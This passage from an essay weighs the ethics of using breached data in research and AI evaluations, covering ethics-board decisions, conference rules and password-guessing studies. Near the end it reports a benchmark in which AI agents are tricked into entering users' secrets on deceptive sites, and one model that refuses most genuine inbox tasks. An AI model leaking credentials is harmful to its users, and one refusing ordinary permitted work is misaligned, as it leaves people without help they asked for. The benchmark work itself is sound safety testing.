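The strength of the worry about incentives depends on how the researcher gets the data. Nobody gains much when a researcher downloads a free list from 2009. But paying for a leak, or telling hackers what data would be useful, can encourage new breaches, and the reply that the harm is already done does not address those.

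### Dignity

Some uses of stolen material repeat the original wrong. The clearest example is viewing images of child abuse, which is itself a harm, however securely the images are stored.

For less extreme material, the case for refusal depends largely on what dignity means. Farahani and Janhonen contrast two accounts. For Kant, dignity is unconditional, so not even the Nazi doctors could take it away, but a later researcher can still wrong the victims by treating them as a resource. The philosopher Quinn objects that this account does not do justice to survivors who say that use of the data harms them. Quinn ties dignity to control over one's own life and concludes that victims or their families should control the data. On that account, Ashley Madison's users lost control over who knew about their private lives, and a researcher who looks them up by name reduces that control slightly further.

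Calculating expected harm cannot settle this disagreement. Zevenbergen (2016) observes in *Ethics in Networked Systems Research* that engineers tend to judge research by its consequences, while philosophers and lawyers tend to ask whether its methods followed a rule. An engineer who shows that the risk of a leak is tiny has not answered someone who objects to being studied at all.

But most computing research does not involve looking at anybody. Quinn's account also gives control to the victims, not to outsiders who refuse on their behalf, and many victims might agree to the research. The dignity argument therefore seems decisive for abuse images and strong for intimate messages or recordings of people being swindled. It is much weaker for password lists, though Schechter noted that a password may contain a phrase its owner shares only with a partner.

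### When an AI company wants the data

The consent argument is stronger when an AI company uses the data, because the company may have no independent board to grant a waiver. The Research Whisperer draws a similar contrast between academics and Troy Hunt, the security consultant who runs Have I Been Pwned. Hunt decides which breaches are too sensitive for public searches by making "a personal judgement call". That worked well for Ashley Madison, where he did not let visitors look up other people's addresses. But an AI company has a commercial interest in the result of its own test, so its private judgement deserves less trust. It could largely meet the objection by giving outside reviewers a veto.

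The legitimacy argument holds up mainly as a rule against creating demand for stolen data. A company that tests every new model may want fresh data each time, and it can afford to pay. A regular buyer with a large budget would give thieves a much stronger reason to steal than an academic citation does. Keeping the evaluation secret would avoid making the theft look respectable to the public, but the company would then never publicly condemn the theft.

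Poor and Davidson's sixth reason also applies more strongly to AI companies. The two academics had only a scraper and got no reply to their email, yet they accepted a worse dataset rather than use breached data. An AI company can pay volunteers, license records from their owners or build a simulated network, so it should have to show that these alternatives fail before it claims to need stolen data.

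The objection from dignity applies to anyone who uses the data, but repeated use by a company could make the wrong greater. An academic might read a victim's messages once for a single paper. If a company builds them into a standard test, it will use them again for every new model, and its staff may reread them whenever they check the results.

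## The case for using breached data under conditions

Supporters of a middle position treat breached data as off limits by default but allow exceptions for particular studies. Like Thomas and colleagues, they want a separate justification for each use. They also put the burden on the researcher to show, before using the data, that the use is acceptable.

The bioethicists Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena gave this position its most detailed form in *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?* (2021). They argue that research using hacked data is usually lawful, because the researchers had no part in the hack, but that lawfulness does not make it ethical. They write only about hacked data, which they define as data obtained through illicit access to a computer or network. This definition excludes files that a company exposed by mistake, though most of their reasoning would apply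 to those too.

### The six conditions

The Register's *Is it OK to use stolen data?* (2021) sets out the conditions that Ienca and Vayena propose. In practice they demand roughly the following:

1. **Uniqueness.** The researchers show that they could not have collected the data by conventional methods. They need to name the alternatives and explain why each falls short.
2. **Benefit.** The research has high social value, and its benefits clearly outweigh the possible harms. Someone has to write both down before the work starts.
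3. **Consent.** If the data identifies people, the researchers get their explicit, informed consent. If that is impossible, the work goes ahead only if the risk is minimal and the benefit obvious.
4. **Traceability.** The researchers keep a record of how and where they obtained all the data.
5. **Privacy.** They state openly that they used identifiable data without consent, and explain how they protected the people in it.
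6. **Board approval.** An ethics board reviews the project.

Ienca gives a slightly different list in an ETH News interview, *We have to ask ourselves what to do with hacked data*. It leaves out consent and instead says that the project must not put anyone at greater risk than the hack already had. Read literally, that is stricter than "minimal" risk, since any stored copy of a password list could leak again. The published "minimal" wording seems more workable.

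Ienca's sixth condition is board approval. Research on public data usually doesn't need it, but he thinks hacked data should be an exception, because individual researchers should not decide for themselves whether they have met the other five conditions.

### Starting from how the data became public

Anne Boustead and Trey Herr published a framework for political scientists in 2020 that pays more attention to the leak itself. In the first of its two stages, an ethics board decides whether a project needs review by asking whether the data identifies anyone, either alone or combined with another dataset, and whether the people in it could reasonably have expected privacy. Boustead and Herr urge boards to be extremely reluctant to conclude that leaked private data has become public, since that conclusion could exempt the project from review.

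The board then decides whether to approve the project. Much of this stage resembles Ienca and Vayena's list, but the answers depend on the history of the leak. A leaker may have altered some files or released only those that suited him, so the researchers should find out what they can about his motives and compare different versions of the same document. The burdens of the research also fall on the people whose data was leaked, who are more likely to be those who cannot opt out of data collection or who rely on badly secured services.

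Ienca and Vayena use "traceability" mainly to mean keeping a record of where the data came from. Boustead and Herr want researchers to use that record to judge whether the data is accurate and whom it over-represents. AI evaluations need the same check, because a model graded against an answer key built from a doctored leak would get the wrong score.

### A stolen hiring system

Researchers who apply the same conditions may still disagree, because some reason from consequences and others from rights. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) presents a hypothetical case in which the two approaches lead to different conclusions.

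A company uses AI to match applicants with jobs, and the public suspects the system of racial and gender bias. Hackers steal all the company's data, including every application and the AI model, and post it online. A research group downloads a copy. Many applicants then publicly ask for the data to be deleted everywhere, and all the public copies disappear. The researchers can use their copy to measure the bias and propose remedies, or do nothing. If they go ahead, they must keep the data after publication in case the company disputes their results.

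A consequentialist would study the data, because the theft has already harmed the applicants and a fairer system would help far more people than the study could upset. Kohno and colleagues reach this answer whether they measure well-being by happiness, satisfied preferences or objective goods such as finding a suitable job.

Someone who reasons from rights, in the tradition of Kant, would not use the breached records. The applicants still have a right to privacy after the theft, and they have said what they want. Using their records to help other people treats them merely as a means. Future applicants have a right to fair treatment, but on this view that right does not permit the researchers to violate the rights of past applicants.

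Under both approaches, the bias is a wrong worth correcting, and the researchers may not publish anything that identifies an applicant. The approaches differ on whether a large enough benefit to others can override a refusal. Kohno and colleagues deliberately chose facts that would force this conflict, and changing those facts can remove much of it. For example, the researchers might delete the applications and test the stolen model on invented applicants instead. They could then look for bias without using anyone's records, but they could not count how many real applicants had lost out, and the company could still object.

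Ienca and Vayena's conditions address both consequences (the benefit condition) and rights (the consent and privacy conditions). When researchers cannot ask for consent, the decision depends largely on consequences. But the applicants in this case could be asked and have refused, so the study would seem to fail the consent condition however great its benefits.

Kohno and colleagues warn decision-makers against choosing an outcome and then finding an ethical framework to justify it. They suggest that researchers publish their reasoning under more than one framework and state their interest in the result.

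### Hacked data from far-right websites

In *Ethical conundrums*, an Australian team describes applying the six conditions to a real project. A doctoral student wanted to test whether certain online behaviours signal that an extremist is moving towards violence. The team considered two hacked datasets. One was the entire database of Iron March, a neo-fascist forum that went offline in 2017, with more than 1,500 user accounts. The other contained over 40 million posts from Gab, a lightly moderated social network. The group that holds the Gab data releases it in full only to verified journalists and researchers, so the team applied for access.

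The team had a good case that the data were unique. Violent extremists are few, and interviewing them can be dangerous. Gab blocks automated collection, and the hacked data included private posts that the researchers could compare with public ones. Iron March's users also wrote with little apparent fear of being watched, which users of later forums were less likely to do.

The researchers decided not to ask users for consent, and their university's ethics board granted a waiver. Asking would have required identifying the users, which the researchers thought would breach Australian privacy law. Some users might have already left the movement, and a message about their past could shame them or draw them back. The researchers also belonged to groups that the far right targets, so contact could have put the researchers in danger.

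One of their arguments is weaker. They expected users to refuse consent because the research would damage the users' cause, but an expected refusal is normally a reason to stop. The research would also fail the test Stuart Schechter proposed at the 2012 workshop, which requires that the great majority of victims would probably consent. The team openly took the side of liberal democracy. That may be a good enough answer for people who were organising violence, but it is less convincing for everyone else with a Gab account.

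The team committed to replacing usernames with codes before analysis and to studying patterns of language rather than individuals. To protect the researchers' mental health, which the six conditions do not mention, it limited the time they could spend viewing the material. It refused to identify users or share the Gab data, and it planned to avoid quoting posts because readers could search for the words. However, it reserved the right to report threats to public safety to the police.

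The team could not guarantee that its codes would protect anyone, because the original data is still available and earlier publications had already identified some users. Tracing the data was also difficult, since researchers cannot always know who carried out a hack or what the hackers left out. The team documented how it had obtained the data but felt that this alone did not meet an ethical threshold. It judged that the benefits outweighed the remaining risks.

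### Writing to the victims of a crypto-wallet breach

Other researchers have used a leak to find people to interview. Abramova and Böhme surveyed customers of Ledger, a French company that sells devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, for *Anatomy of a High-Profile Data Breach* (2023). In December 2020 someone posted the names, home addresses, email addresses and phone numbers of about 272,000 Ledger customers. The researchers wanted to know what had happened to these people since the leak.

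The researchers downloaded the file the next day and erased everything except the email addresses, which they kept on a USB drive in a safe. They consulted their university's data protection officer and obtained approval from its ethics board. They sent one unsolicited email to each of about 31,600 randomly chosen customers. Only 186 people agreed to take part, and the researchers analysed 104 responses, or about one for every 300 emails sent.

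Ten respondents reported financial losses, though only four of the losses seemed likely or very likely to be connected with the breach. Two had received convincing parcels containing a tampered device. Thirty were at least moderately worried about their physical safety, which is understandable when criminals know where they live and that they may own cryptocurrency.

Abramova and Böhme sent no reminders or personalised messages, though these might have produced more responses. They also offered no payment, partly because people might have answered more than once. They stopped once they had enough responses, although they had asked the board for up to 500. They declined to work with Ledger, to keep the study independent, but told the company about it in advance. After the survey they deleted the addresses.

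After Gmail marked the first batch of emails as spam, the researchers adjusted the technical headers of later ones. This decision is harder to defend because, although the invitations were honest, a spam filter is one of the few protections that victims of a leaked mailing list have.

The team also underestimated the burden on other people. Some recipients telephoned or wrote to university staff to check that the researchers were real. Ledger had asked customers to report suspicious emails, so the survey may have made work for its support staff. The researchers later asked Ledger how much, but never received an estimate. They also received 17 requests to erase an address or stop using it, and four messages of explicit support. Most people did not reply, so we cannot tell whether they minded.

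### Applying the conditions to a fraud test

Suppose an AI company wants to know whether its new model can write convincing personalised scams. It downloads a customer database stolen from a retailer. For each customer, it gives the model the person's name, contact details and purchases, and asks for a message that would persuade them to reveal a bank password. Human raters score the messages, and nobody sends them. This example is invented, but it is a natural way to design such a test.

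| Condition | How the proposed test fares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | The company has not tried invented customers or paid volunteers | Fails for now |
| Benefit | The score could decide which safeguards the model needs | Could pass |
| Consent | No customer agreed, and the risk is more than minimal | Fails |
| Traceability | The company can record where it found the database | Could pass |
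| Privacy | The model and the raters see real names and purchases | Fails |
| Board approval | The company has no outside board | Fails, but the company can fix it |

The failure on consent is the most serious. The company might argue that asking thousands of strangers for consent is impossible, but it would still have to show that the risk was minimal. The test turns each customer's record into a finished scam addressed to that customer. If the results leaked, they would be more useful to a criminal than the original database. Even the much simpler Ledger leak was followed by widespread phishing, and 33 of the 104 people surveyed reported blackmail or threats to disclose their data.

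The design itself causes the privacy failure, because the details that identify a customer also make the scam convincing. Replacing the names would help, but an unusual set of purchases can still identify someone.

The company could instead take only totals from the database, such as how many customers bought garden furniture, and use them to invent customers. That would largely solve the problems with privacy and consent. But the company would find it harder to claim that the breached data is unique, since ordinary market research could probably supply the same totals.

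### Whether anyone could pass

One objection is that the conditions are too loose. Ienca and Vayena do not say how much social value counts as high or how little risk counts as minimal, and a researcher who wants the data can probably write a justification that satisfies each condition. The Australian team checked its own project against the conditions and found that it met them.

Uniqueness is especially easy to manipulate because it depends on how researchers phrase their question. Studying the language of Iron March requires posts from Iron March, but a broader question, such as how extremists talk before they turn violent, might have other sources. Abramova and Böhme justified their method by saying that they had no other way to reach a significant number of cryptocurrency owners who were also customers of a breached security company. Yet the victims had a Reddit forum, which the researchers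 read when designing the survey. They had a reasonable argument for preferring the leaked list, which gave them confidence that respondents were real customers, but it was not the only source.

The conditions still exclude some projects. By Poor and Davidson's own account, their proposed study of Patreon fails the uniqueness condition. The study that looked up named executives in the Ashley Madison data would have difficulty meeting the privacy condition, and the fraud test fails several conditions.

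More specific questions can also make the conditions harder to evade. The University of Wolverhampton's *Toward Ethical Research Using Datasets of Illicit Origin*, a guide to ethical approval based largely on the work of Thomas and colleagues, asks applicants which encryption they will use, whether the research will reveal identities, and whether criminals could use the results. It also notes that unique data is a benefit only if it is useful. Reviewers can check an answer about encryption, but assessing social value will always require judgement, so much depends on who the reviewers are.

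### Whether consent is possible at all

The opposite objection is that the conditions are too strict, because researchers can hardly ever get consent from people whose data was leaked. Someone may first learn of the breach from the request. SoS-VO's *People Don't Realize They're Data Breach Victims* reports on a University of Michigan study in which researchers showed 413 people breaches that contained their data. The participants had not known about 74% of these breaches.

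Asking victims for consent also raises a problem of principle, because researchers must first use the stolen data to find them. Kohno and colleagues point out that on a strict view of rights, this use itself violates the victims' privacy. In Abramova and Böhme's study, 31,600 people received an email without having consented to the use of their address, although everyone who took the survey consented to it.

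This objection rules out consent as an absolute requirement, but Ienca and Vayena do not treat it as one. They hold studies that lack consent to a higher standard on risk and benefit. The danger is that researchers will routinely use data without consent and stop thinking about what the victims would want.

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, gives a fuller set of requirements for waiving consent in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She was discussing a study that exposed Reddit users to AI-written messages without their consent. Besides the usual requirements that the risk be low and that no other method be available, she wants the knowledge to be worth the waiver. She says researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible, explain why they did not ask, and let them withdraw their data.

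That last duty is hard to combine with good privacy protection. A team that has deleted every name and email address from a leaked list cannot notify the people on it, or find and remove one person's record. For a password list, deleting the identifiers probably protects people more than a chance to withdraw would. The team could still announce publicly which leak it used and why.

Researchers can also ask people who are not in the leak how they feel about the data being used. *Data Breaches* (Comanescu, 2018) describes a survey that asked 10,212 people how comfortable they were with eight scenarios for handling exposed data. A company planning an evaluation could commission a similar survey about its own proposed use. The answers would not be consent from the victims, but they would give an ethics board better evidence of what most people would accept than the company's own guess.

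## What ethics boards and conferences have decided

Ienca and Vayena's last condition is approval by an ethics board, which both the Australian team and the Ledger researchers unusually obtained. Most of the research on illicit data that Thomas and colleagues examined in 2017 does not mention an ethics board, and boards consulted about such research have often said that it does not need their review.

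### The 2017 tally

Thomas and colleagues looked for ethics board decisions in 28 works that used illicit data, including password studies, malware analyses and papers based on leaked intelligence documents. Two had board approval, two reported an exemption, and 24 did not mention a board. Twelve of the 28 had an ethics section.

The two approvals in the tally were for the password studies by Kelley's and Das's teams. Their boards approved the surveys but not the use of leaked passwords, so the tally contains no case in which a board is known to have approved the use of illicit data.

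The group describes its choice of papers as subjective. It began with papers its members knew, then found more through searches and by following citations in both directions. It favoured work that mentioned ethical issues or raised interesting ones, so the 43% share with an ethics section is probably higher than in the field as a whole. The sample is also too small and mixed to show whether practice was improving.

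Such a count also misses any authors who consulted a board but did not report it in the paper. It cannot show how often boards refuse studies, because a refused study is unlikely to be published.

### Why boards exempt this research

Boards that exempt research on leaked data are usually following their rules. *An Ethical Review Framework for Studies of Leaked Data*, a set of slides by Mooso from the University of California San Diego, describes two ways such a study can avoid full review in the United States. If the researcher cannot readily identify anyone in the file, the study does not count as research on human subjects. If people are identifiable, the study may still qualify for "exempt category 4(i)", which covers the reuse of identifiable private information that is publicly available. Mooso reports that earlier discussions among ethics-board staff suggested the WikiLeaks documents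 would qualify for this exemption.

Exempting public data from ethics review makes sense for something like a court record, which an official published on purpose. But if the exemption also covers leaks, hackers who post a file online remove the protection that a board would have given the people in it.

Thomas and colleagues criticise two exemptions, both for studies of booters, services that knock websites offline for a fee. Karami, Park and McCoy (2016) analysed booters' leaked databases and obtained an exemption on the grounds that the data was public and held no personally identifiable information. The other exemption went to a study that Thomas himself led, which used leaked attack logs to check his team's measurements of attacks. The reason given was that the study had no human subjects and raised no ethical concerns.

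These reasons are hard to reconcile with what booter databases can contain: customers' names and email addresses, scrambled passwords, security questions, payment records, and messages between customers and staff. The attack logs also list the IP addresses of targets. An email address often includes its owner's name, and some countries, including Germany, may treat an IP address as personal data. Both the customers who paid for attacks and the victims of those attacks could be harmed if a researcher identified them. Thomas and colleagues point out that both studies measured human behaviour, and that the researchers might well have identified individuals if they had tried.

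In the boards' defence, both teams used safeguards and had clear ethical justifications. Thomas's team needed only the attack logs, while Karami's also used payment records, price lists and counts of users. A board could reasonably have approved either study on condition that the team deleted all other data. But when a board exempts a study, it sets no such condition, and nobody outside the team checks what data the team keeps.

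The same reasoning led a board to clear a study that caused a public outcry. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, to see whether they would accept it. The researchers did not ask for the developers' consent. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, report that the researchers consulted their board only during peer review, and that the board found no human subjects in the work. A leading conference accepted the paper for its 2021 edition, but the researchers later withdrew it.

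### Two decisions from 2026

Boards still reason this way. Two teams reported decisions in 2026 on illicit data that people and companies had exposed by accident.

Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about 10 million websites for exposed API keys, which programs use like passwords to reach online services. They found 1,748 working keys. Some belonged to major banks, and others to public-safety systems that handle sensitive personal data.

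Demir and colleagues' ethics board determined that their research did not involve human subjects. The researchers do not report what they told the board, which matters because they did more than read web pages. Their software tested whether a key worked by sending it to the service that had issued it. They had checked beforehand that these requests were harmless. For example, the request to Amazon's cloud service only returns an account identifier, and the software recorded whether the service accepted the key but did not store the reply. Even so, the team was using other people's credentials without permission, and a board that knew this might have wanted to discuss it.

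The team took several precautions that it does not attribute to the board. It restricted access to the keys, used only their first 15 characters when searching older copies of websites, and published the code of its monitoring program but no data. It also sent 9,746 emails to warn the owners, quoting only part of each key. More than half of the emails bounced, but within two weeks the number of publicly visible keys had halved. Owners had cancelled only about a quarter of the working keys by then. If an owner deletes a key from a web page without cancelling it, anyone who copied it can still use it.

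*The Silent Spill* (Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues, 2026) studied web links that security scanners, archives and text-sharing sites had made public. The researchers' system flagged 12,331 of about 6.1 million links as probable leaks. Some opened pages for resetting strangers' passwords, and others opened contracts awaiting signature.

Ramadan and colleagues describe their exchange with their university's research ethics office in more detail. They told the office that they would collect links from public sources and would not interact with human subjects, get around access controls, or enter any system that required a login. The office replied that the project did not need formal review because it analysed publicly accessible information and was not human-subjects research. The researchers do not report telling the office that the pages might show names, phone numbers or job offers, though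 they later contacted 30 affected individuals.

The team set itself strict limits anyway. It used its own accounts to recreate all 24 types of password-reset and backup-code link, and confirmed that visiting one would not cancel a credential or generate a new code. It inspected only a small sample by hand, kept the data on one encrypted disk that only the lead researcher could access, and promised to destroy it afterwards. It also chose not to try any of the 83 API keys it found.

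The two teams made different decisions about testing the keys they found, apparently without help from an ethics board. Demir's team had a good reason to test its keys. Its software first flagged about 2 million strings, of which fewer than one in a thousand were working keys. Without testing, the count would have been almost useless and most of the warnings would have been false alarms. Ramadan's team took less risk, but it cannot say how many of its 83 keys worked. An ethics board could have helped the teams weigh that choice.

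### A board that looked further

Some boards examine a study even when the regulations allow them to exempt it. Mooso argues that boards are ethics bodies as well as regulators, and that leaked data can have an "ick" factor that an exemption does not remove. The slides describe how one board handled a request, with the countries and the researcher disguised.

The researcher wanted to know whether a country's army favoured some ethnic groups in promotions. The evidence was leaked military records, released by journalists from a country fighting that army. The researcher planned to match the soldiers' surnames with data on the usual ethnic origin of each surname.

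The board applied Ienca and Vayena's six conditions and, at the suggestion of local ethics experts, added a seventh, authenticity. A consultant who knew the country advised that the study would probably only confirm what its soldiers already knew. The researcher supplied a plan for protecting the new inferences about ethnicity, and confirmed that they had no part in the hack and that conventional routes, such as a freedom-of-information request, would not produce the data. The board asked for a plan to check the records against the known ethnic make-up of the country and its army, then declared the study exempt.

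The review was more thorough than the word "exempt" suggests, though parts of it look weak. If the soldiers already knew about the bias, publishing it would do little harm but also less good. The authenticity check could catch a leaker who had added or removed members of an ethnic group, but not one who had changed members' ranks, which the study depended on.

The exemption for Arfer and Jones's Ashley Madison study also seems to have followed a full review. Readers cannot tell from the word "exempt" alone how much time a board spent on a request.

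| Research | Illicit data | Board's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Kelley (2012); Das (2014) | Leaked passwords | Approved the surveys only |
| Karami (2016) | Booter databases | Exempt: public, no identifiable information |
| Thomas (2017) | Booter databases | Exempt: no human subjects or ethical concerns |
| Arfer and Jones | Ashley Madison records | Exempt |
| Abramova and Böhme (2023) | Ledger customers' email addresses | Approved |
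| Australian far-right study | Gab and Iron March posts | Approved, with a waiver of consent |
| Case described by Mooso | Leaked military records | Exempt, after an ethical review |
| Demir and colleagues | Exposed API keys | Not human-subjects research |
| Ramadan and colleagues | Private pages behind public links | No formal review needed |

The two clear approvals went to a team that wrote to people whose data was in the leak and a team that planned to study individual users' posts. These are only the decisions researchers chose to report, but they fit a pattern in which boards engage most when they can picture a particular person the research might upset.

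### University guidance

The University of Wolverhampton's guide advises researchers to seek approval because illicit data may identify people. It warns that projects can pass review merely because they involve a dataset and no human subjects. Applicants have to consider the people in the data, intermediaries such as service providers, and the leaker. They also have to consider whether the work could distress or endanger the researchers or encourage more leaks.

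The guide follows Thomas and colleagues too closely to count as a second opinion, and it overstates some of their conclusions. They wrote that possessing malware could be illegal, but the guide says that possessing malware source code is illegal. They observed that none of the studies of leaked criminal forums mentioned safeguards for the data, which the guide reports as a finding that none of the studies was ethical. A board that relied on the guide alone might turn down lawful and useful research.

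Good guidance also needs reviewers who understand the subject. According to Thomas and colleagues, some boards still treat every project like a medical trial and can delay research by months without improving it. Their own board at Cambridge has computing specialists and aims to answer simple requests within five working days. They add that applying can benefit researchers themselves, because a board's involvement may shift legal risk to the university or oblige it to provide legal help.

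### Security conferences as a second check

Security researchers publish much of their work at conferences, where reviewers can object to research that an ethics board exempted or never saw. Sri Ramulu and colleagues analysed all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024. They found that 839 did not discuss ethics, 270 had a dedicated ethics section, and 45 discussed ethics elsewhere. Most of the 839 contained theory, proofs or system designs, or proposed ways of finding flaws, so the lack of an ethics discussion is often unsurprising.

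Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 99 mentioned approval by an ethics board, compared with 52 of the other 1,038. These numbers cover all security research, not just research on illicit data, but they suggest that security studies seldom get board approval unless they involve human subjects.

The conferences have built up their own rules since 2013, when USENIX Security first mentioned ethics in its call for papers. In 2022 USENIX Security and another of the four, IEEE Security and Privacy, set up research ethics committees. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, link this partly to the controversy over the Linux study. When a reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members question its authors and make a recommendation. The conference's chairs make the final decision, as the committee has no formal power to reject the paper.

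A conference ethics committee sees the research only after the researchers have done it. It can reject the paper, which may deter others, but it cannot prevent any harm the research has already done. Conferences also disagree. One person whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed had seen one leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it.

The rules that USENIX, the association behind USENIX Security, set for its 2026 conference were demanding. Every paper had to include an appendix on ethics. By default, it had to cover everyone the research might affect, the possible harms, and the reasons for going ahead. Several of the rules bear directly on breached data:

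- Studying data that users expect and want to keep private can violate their rights, even if it causes no tangible harm.
- Researchers may not justify a method merely by pointing to earlier work that used it.
- Approval by an ethics board is not enough, because boards are not expected to know the norms of security research.
- Sometimes the most ethical choice is not to do the research, or not to publish it.

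These rules exclude the "not the first" argument. They also weaken the claim of no additional harm, because studying a password list may violate the privacy of the passwords' owners even if the team stores the list perfectly. They do not ban leaked data, so a team can still argue that the benefits justify using it. ACM CCS, another of the four conferences, adopted the same policy for 2026 and told authors that board approval was "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient".

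USENIX (2026) has since dropped the compulsory appendix for its 2027 conference. It still strongly encourages authors to discuss ethics and may reject papers on ethical grounds, but it expects established research approaches to need only limited ethical analysis. Password research could therefore receive little scrutiny. Researchers have studied the RockYou list for well over a decade, so a new team could fairly call its approach established, which would in effect bring back the "not the first" argument.

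When USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory for 2025, it rejected over 20% of papers in the first round, mainly for lacking one, according to Hantke and colleagues. One conference chair told them that almost everyone hated the requirement. Two junior researchers admitted copying their ethics text from other papers or having an AI model write it. But more than half of the 20 people interviewed said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their research.

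Sri Ramulu and colleagues note that the US Department of Homeland Security has archived the Menlo Report, which conferences recommend to authors, and has not published a replacement.

### Who reviews the data in an AI evaluation

These checks can easily miss an AI evaluation. A company that pays for its own test may never have it reviewed by an outside board, and a government institute may avoid review if its test has no human subjects. Conference reviewers would see the test only if the organisation submitted a paper about it, and by then the test would be over.

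Some AI companies, evaluation firms and government institutes may have their own boards that review test data. The decisions described above come from universities and academic conferences, so they would not reveal such boards. An organisation with one could easily make the board's work visible by publishing what the test's builders told the board and what it answered. Ramadan and colleagues did this in a single paragraph, and outsiders can see what their ethics office may have overlooked only because they did.

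Asking an ordinary ethics board might not help much either. A board would normally review an uplift study because it recruits volunteers, but the board might look only at how the study treats them, as happened with the password surveys. A company could then truthfully report that a board had approved its study, although nobody had considered the stolen customer records or the virology answer key that the study used.

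Automated tests have no volunteers, and a board that follows the American definition of a human subject would probably find none in a test built on leaked passwords without usernames. It would probably decide the same about a test built on malware or on expert advice about growing a virus, because such material may contain no private information. The human-subjects rules also do not cover the strangers whom a criminal might attack with the malware or the virology advice.

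Thomas and colleagues recommend seeking approval whenever research could harm people, whether or not it has human subjects. That seems the right standard for AI evaluations too, since it would cover the password list, the malware and the virology answers. The reviewers would need to know enough about security or biology to judge the danger, which a typical university board may not. They could reasonably start with the questions in the 2026 USENIX rules, provided they ask the company those questions before it builds the test.

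## Whether a valid cyber or fraud test needs real victims' data

Before a company builds a test from stolen records, reviewers should ask whether the test needs them. This is largely a question of fact, because a company can build one version with real data and another with a substitute, then see whether they would lead to different decisions. Few researchers have made this comparison, though many assert that only real data works or that invented data is good enough.

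### What real data adds and what invented data loses

Real data records how people really behave and gives evaluators an answer key that does not depend on their own assumptions. It also contains messy details, such as typing errors and conversations that trail off, which make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested.

Without an independent answer key, a test can become circular. *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025), a scam-detection project, used a single prompt to have ChatGPT-4o write conversations and score how risky each one was. The project used the results as training data. If it had used them as a test, a high score would have shown only that a detector agreed with ChatGPT-4o.

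Invented data can also be repetitive. *TeleAntiFraud 2.0* (2026) presents a set of synthetic phone calls whose plots come from summaries of real cases, arranged in branching "trees" that end in either fraud or a lawful call. The paper measures detection with an F1 score, which combines missed frauds and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. The score was 0.883 on familiar trees but 0.605 on trees left out of the training data. This drop shows that a detector can learn a generator's plots without learning to recognise fraud in general. It doesn't measure the gap between invented and real fraud, because all the calls were synthetic.

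For some questions, however, synthetic data is better. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) examined how the instructions given to an AI email assistant affect its ability to spot phishing, meaning fraudulent messages that try to obtain passwords or money. It tested 11 models under 10 sets of instructions on the same 2,000 synthetic emails. Real phishing collections would have worked poorly because their links expire within hours and researchers cannot balance their categories.

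They also argued that using artificial emails had not distorted the results, because the models approved 98.7% of the legitimate ones. This is weak evidence, because the legitimate emails may just have been easy to recognise.

### Passwords, real and invented

Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026), in *PassGPT+*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 further on 9.5 million leaked passwords from the RockYou list and tested it on 2.4 million others from the same list. With 100 million guesses, it found 22.53% of the test passwords, compared with 19.37% for PassGPT, a similar model trained only on passwords. The new model was also larger and trained for longer, so GPT-2's prior knowledge of ordinary language may not explain the whole gain.

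RockYou dates from 2009, so Anand's team also tried the same model on passwords from a 2020 leak, after removing any that appeared in RockYou. It guessed 17.72% of them, or 79% of its earlier rate. This suggests that an old list, which adds little new risk, is still a fair guide to newer passwords, so evaluators may not need to download a fresh breach. Corrias and colleagues had also found that models can guess passwords from communities they were not trained on. But Anand's team tried only one model on the 2020 list, so the result does not show whether an old list would rank several models correctly.

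The test also discards how often each password was used, which is part of what makes real data valuable. It counts each distinct password once, so "123456" has no more weight than a password that one person chose, and the 22.53% is not the share of accounts an attacker could open.

In *When Intelligence Fails*, Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested password guessing without victims' data. They used Faker, a program that invents records, to create profiles of 20,000 fictional people with names, birth dates, hobbies and email addresses. They gave each profile to three small language models and asked for ten likely passwords. The best model found the right password for 1.34% of the profiles. A simple rule-based program did far better, with a success rate reported as 21.9% in the paper's table and 33.07% in its text.

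Rehman and colleagues concluded that language models, without further training, cannot match how real users choose passwords. Their test could not show this, because none of the passwords seems to have belonged to a real user. They do not explain where the passwords they counted as correct came from. Nobody could guess random strings in ten tries, so the passwords were probably built from the profiles by simple rules. If so, the rule-based program may have done better because it used similar rules.

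Tests on real passwords gave very different results. Zou, An and Wang (2025), in *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, adapted language models to password guessing and tested them on 11 real datasets. When the model had personal information about ordinary users, it guessed 12.54% to 31.63% of their passwords within 100 tries. The two studies also differ in their models, training and number of guesses, so the difference in data cannot explain the whole gap. Still, a company that relied on the Faker test could have wrongly concluded that language models pose little threat to passwords.

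Targeted guessing of this kind is also the hardest to test without breached data, because the evaluator needs each person's details alongside their password. Most password research is defensible because it removes those details. An evaluator could use volunteers instead. Hanamsagar, Woo and colleagues collected participants' real passwords and asked them to explain their habits. A company could pay people for passwords they were about to change. Volunteers may not be typical, and few would share a bank password, but a few hundred volunteers would be enough to distinguish a model that guesses 1% of passwords from one that guesses 30%.

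Some tests need no real passwords. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks for a user, would enter the user's secrets on a fake website. The team invented 15 online services and every password and identity record, and ran the test on a local machine with web addresses that internet standards reserve for testing and documentation.

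In one part of the test, the user asked the agent to sign in to an account. Half of the 512 cases led to a deceptive page with a flaw such as a misspelt address or an unencrypted connection. The seven models gave away information in 19.9% to 76.7% of the deceptive cases. In another part, the user asked the agent only to sort an inbox. Claude Opus 4.8 gave away information in 1.8% of the deceptive cases there, but it also failed to act on 88.3% of the genuine requests.

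Invented secrets make CredLeakBench as accurate as stolen passwords would, without putting the passwords' owners at risk. The evaluators know every secret in advance, so they can search a log of what the agent submitted to see whether any of them leaked. The benchmark measures whether someone can trick a model, not whether the model can help a criminal, but the same method works in a simulated network where a model has to find a password and use it.

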